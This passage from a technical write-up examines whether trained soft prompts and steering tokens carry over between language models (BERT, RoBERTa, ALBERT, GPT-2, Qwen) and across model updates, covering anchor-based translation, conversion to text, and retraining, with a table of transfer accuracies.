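| New model | Nearest words | Projector | Anchors | Prompt written by people | Prompt trained on the new model |
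|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.3% | 23.5% | 31.3% | 30.6% | 50.6% |
| BERT-large | 10.4% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.2% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 11.0% | 20.2% | 25.1% | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11.7% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 18.6% | 43.0% |
| ALBERT-large | 12.3% | 14.4% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 43.8% |

Translating prompts with anchors works far better than copying them, but the translated prompts reach only 53 to 62 per cent of the accuracy of prompts trained on the new model. The translation step loses little accuracy. Encoding a RoBERTa-base prompt with anchors and decoding it for the same model gave 45.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.2 per cent for direct training. Most of the loss must therefore come from differences between the models.

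The translated prompts also have only a small advantage over ordinary words. Prompts from RoBERTa-base beat human-written prompts on four of the five new models, mostly by a small margin, and prompts from BERT-base beat them on only one. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that prompts from both models surpass the human-written ones.

Other results suggest that steering tokens would be harder to transfer between models. Prompts trained on larger models transferred less well, and those from RoBERTa-large scored between 3 and 12 per cent on other models. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large model has many different prompts that work equally well, so the one found in training may suit only that model. Their largest source models had a few hundred million weights, while the models in steering research have billions. Prompts of five embeddings also transferred better than prompts of one, and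 a steering token is a single embedding.

GPT-2, which writes text from left to right as current language models do, was also a poor source. Prompts trained on it scored at most 7 per cent on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, far less than prompts written by people. Transfer in the other direction was more successful. Prompts trained on RoBERTa-base scored about 14 per cent on three sizes of GPT-2, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for prompts written by people and 32 to 34 per cent for prompts trained directly on those models. The reason the two directions differ is unknown.

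### After a model update

An old token may keep some of its effect after a model update if the developer continues training from the old weights, because the coordinates probably stay much the same. If the developer instead trains a new model from random weights, the old token is no more likely to work than a token from another company's model.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a test of whether soft prompts transfer between two generations of models that process both images and text. The researchers trained soft prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, copied the embeddings into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, and compared them with written descriptions of the prompts obtained from the older model. The copied embeddings did better on 18 of 20 datasets, by an average of 2.3 points of mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model finds objects in images.

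This is much better than the near-total failure of copying between BERT and RoBERTa, and it suggests that the two Qwen models share some of their coordinates. But the researchers conclude that most of the prompts' value is specific to the original model. The comparison shows only that the numbers were more useful than one particular description. A prompt for finding objects in images may be harder to put into words than "Answer in French", so the comparison could turn out differently for a steering token.

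Fine-tuning raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. An adapter can leave a steering token's embedding unchanged, but it changes the layers that process the token. Brief training on medical questions might hardly affect a French token. Training that changes when a model refuses could affect a safety token much more, because that token was trained to work with the old pattern of refusals.

If the new model's embeddings have a different length, the program stops with an error. If the length is the same, these failures are easy to miss, because the program runs as usual and the token may only do less than before. A service that relies on control tokens to keep betting advice from minors would therefore have to measure refusals and over-refusals again after every update. For a token trained by self-distillation, the developer can also calculate the distillation loss on the new version, which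 shows how far the token's effect differs from that of the written instruction.

### Moving the words or the recipe

Text is easier to transfer between models than a vector because every language model accepts it, including commercial models whose embeddings aren't public. A developer could ask the old model to describe a token and give the description to the new one. Hewitt and colleagues' long descriptions worked nearly as well on Gemma itself as the trained words, on average, and the synonym "lack" carried over to a Gemini model.

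*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) automates this step with a model trained to turn soft prompts into text. The translator works with prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers assume, but have not tested, that every other base model would need its own translator. Each translator would need training only once, and the text it produces could then be given to any model.

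A token trained by self-distillation doesn't need to be translated into words, because the developer already has the instruction that served as the teacher. To move to a new model, the developer may only need to type that instruction, such as "Answer in French". This gives up any advantage the token had over the instruction, which was at most a few percentage points for most models. Translation is more useful for tokens learned from examples, where nobody has written a good description.

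The other option is to train the token again. Radevski and colleagues trained new tokens for every model in their study. When they write that their tokens "generalize well across different model families and sizes", their results therefore support the claim that the training method works across models, though better on some than others, but not that a token trained on Qwen would work on Llama.

Repeating the recipe on a new model takes less work than the first attempt. The training answers came from a separate model, so a developer can reuse them for any new model. The developer still has to train the behaviour tokens and the composition token again and rerun the tests.

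Moving a trained vector to a new model would save work mainly when the original training data is private or lost, or when the new model is too large for the developer to calculate gradients through it. Su and colleagues' projectors don't help in the second case, because training them requires those gradients. The anchor method needs only the new model's embedding table, but its results so far come from models much smaller than those used with steering tokens.
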